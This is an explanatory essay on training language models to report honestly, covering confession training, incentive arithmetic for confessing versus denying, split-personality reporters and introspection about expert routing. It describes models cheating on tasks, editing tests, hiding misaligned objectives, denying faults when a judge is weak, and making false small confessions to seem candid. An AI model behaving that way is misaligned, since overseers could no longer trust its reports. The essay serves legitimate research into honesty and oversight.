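OpenAI has tried to train models to report honestly on what they have done, as well as on what they know. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how GPT-5 went through ordinary reinforcement learning on various tasks. A quarter of the time, training switched to a procedure in which the model did the task and then wrote a separate report on whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy, confessing any violations.

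The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got by cheating and can also get the reward for honesty. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the informant keeps the proceeds.

An example with invented numbers shows why this should help. Suppose a shortcut earns one point on the task, a report that the judge accepts as honest earns another, and the judge catches 30% of false denials.

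| | Confess | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps the task reward | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Confessing forfeits the task reward | 1.0 | 1.7 |

When confessions are rewarded separately from the task, even a weak judge is enough to ensure that confessing earns more reward than denying. If the model lost its task reward by confessing, it would earn more by denying unless the judge caught every lie. The same problem would return if the developer later used confessions to decide which task answers to penalise. Because the rewards are separate, confession training makes cheating easier to find but does nothing by itself to stop it.

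A judge that can't verify confessions weakens the incentive to confess. If it catches no false denials, confessing and denying both earn two points, so the reward no longer favours the truth. If it catches 30% of false denials but also rejects 40% of true confessions for lack of evidence, the model does better to deny, earning 1.7 points instead of 1.6. This happens for much the same reason that an untested verdict could score higher than an honest attempt in the bluffing experiments. The log would help the judge check a confession such as "I read only the abstracts", but not "I gave the trials less weight than I claimed".

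*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the false negative rates in OpenAI's tests as low, meaning that the confessions seldom left out misbehaviour. Supervisors most want to avoid such omissions, but the false positive rate also matters, because a model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives and its confessions would be useless.

Even an honest confession will leave out a mistake, such as a misremembered trial, that nothing in the model's computation marks as one.

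There is some evidence that training models to admit one kind of fault can lead them to admit others. *Split Personality Training* summarises work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden, misaligned objectives, which the training had not covered. This result is encouraging because factual mistakes and hidden objectives are very different things to admit.

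Training a model to report honestly might make it worse at its main task, since both depend on the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters that are switched off during the main task, so training them can't change how the model does it.

### Training reports on internal states

A developer can also reward a model's descriptions of its internal states if software can measure those states. Geiping (2026) did this in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, using states that occur in every conversation. In humans, proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are, which an observer can check by looking.

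Many current models are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Geiping's questions included which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat", how uncertain the model had been about the next token, and at which layer its prediction had settled. The text of the conversation doesn't contain the answers, but the software can record them.

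Training changes a model's parameters, which changes the correct answers to questions about its internal state. A label that was correct earlier may describe a state that no longer occurs, and the model could match it only by guessing from the surrounding words. Geiping therefore took each label from the same computation that produced the answer. The method also gave little weight to examples whose answer a simple table could predict from the word alone, which reduced the benefit of memorising each word's usual expert.

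The models learned to answer most of the question types, first in fixed templates and then in free conversation, but they did not learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. Models with as many as 256 experts per layer, where a random guess would be right once in 256 attempts, became somewhat accurate. When training had changed the right answer to a question, the main model mostly gave the new one, which suggests that it had not just memorised old labels.

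The skill carried over to conversations with more turns than in training, and to questions about the routing behind an earlier answer about routing. Geiping also altered the router's choices, which had never happened in training, and the reports stayed above chance except when an expert chosen completely at random replaced the top one. This is fairly good evidence of grounding, because the text stayed the same and only the computation changed.

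The model did less well on a finer test. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can decide which one the router picks, even when the text is identical. The model could name one of the two, but couldn't identify which one the router had picked.

Geiping cites work from 2026 by Hahami and colleagues, and by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect changes that researchers had injected into their activations. But a model that learns to detect these changes has not necessarily learned to describe what it does without them. Geiping's own questions are about a model's undisturbed processing, though they concern quantities that few users would ask about.

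In 2023 Perez and Long proposed that training models on questions with known answers might make them more reliable on questions without known answers. Geiping's results offer little support for this so far. The trained models' scores on standard tests of honesty and truthfulness stayed broadly the same. The models did slightly better at introspective questions about hypothetical sentences, and they less often claimed human attributes, such as being able to scratch someone's head.

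### Learning to look candid

Rewarding self-reports may teach a model what looks candid to the checker. A judge without access to the logs might find "I should admit that I read one paper too quickly" more believable than "I found no problems". Training would then favour small confessions, whether or not they were true. The reward model described earlier, which favoured signs of diligence, had a similar effect. Models trained on it left most ordinary questions unanswered.

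Confessions would be bad evidence if a model often made them when it had done nothing wrong. Suppose a model skips a paper in 20% of its jobs, and confesses in 95% of those jobs and 5% of the others. When it confesses, the chance that it skipped a paper is 83%. If a second model skips papers and confesses to it at the same rates, but also confesses in 90% of the jobs where it skipped nothing, that chance is only 21%. A test that counted only missed faults would rate the two models equally, because both confess to the same share of real faults.

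Researchers can counter this by giving the model jobs where they already know what it should report. They can include an unreadable file in some jobs and leave every file intact in others, then reward the model for admitting the gap in the first group and for reporting none in the second. A model that always confesses would fail the second group. Researchers can also leave some kinds of fault out of training and use them only for evaluation. For example, they might give a model trained to admit skipped files a job that it can pass by editing the tests. If it edits them and admits it, it has learned to report more than the kinds of fault it was trained to admit.

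Planted cases have to resemble real ones, or the model may learn to be candid only when a job looks staged. Withheld tests also need known answers. Researchers can withhold questions about routing, skipped files or injected words and later compare the model's reports with the record, but no such record exists for "I feel content". A model that names its experts correctly has earned some trust about routing. The other statements of Goldman's astronomer draw on the same ability as the ones that were checked, but nobody has shown that a model's report of contentment would draw on the ability it uses to report routing.
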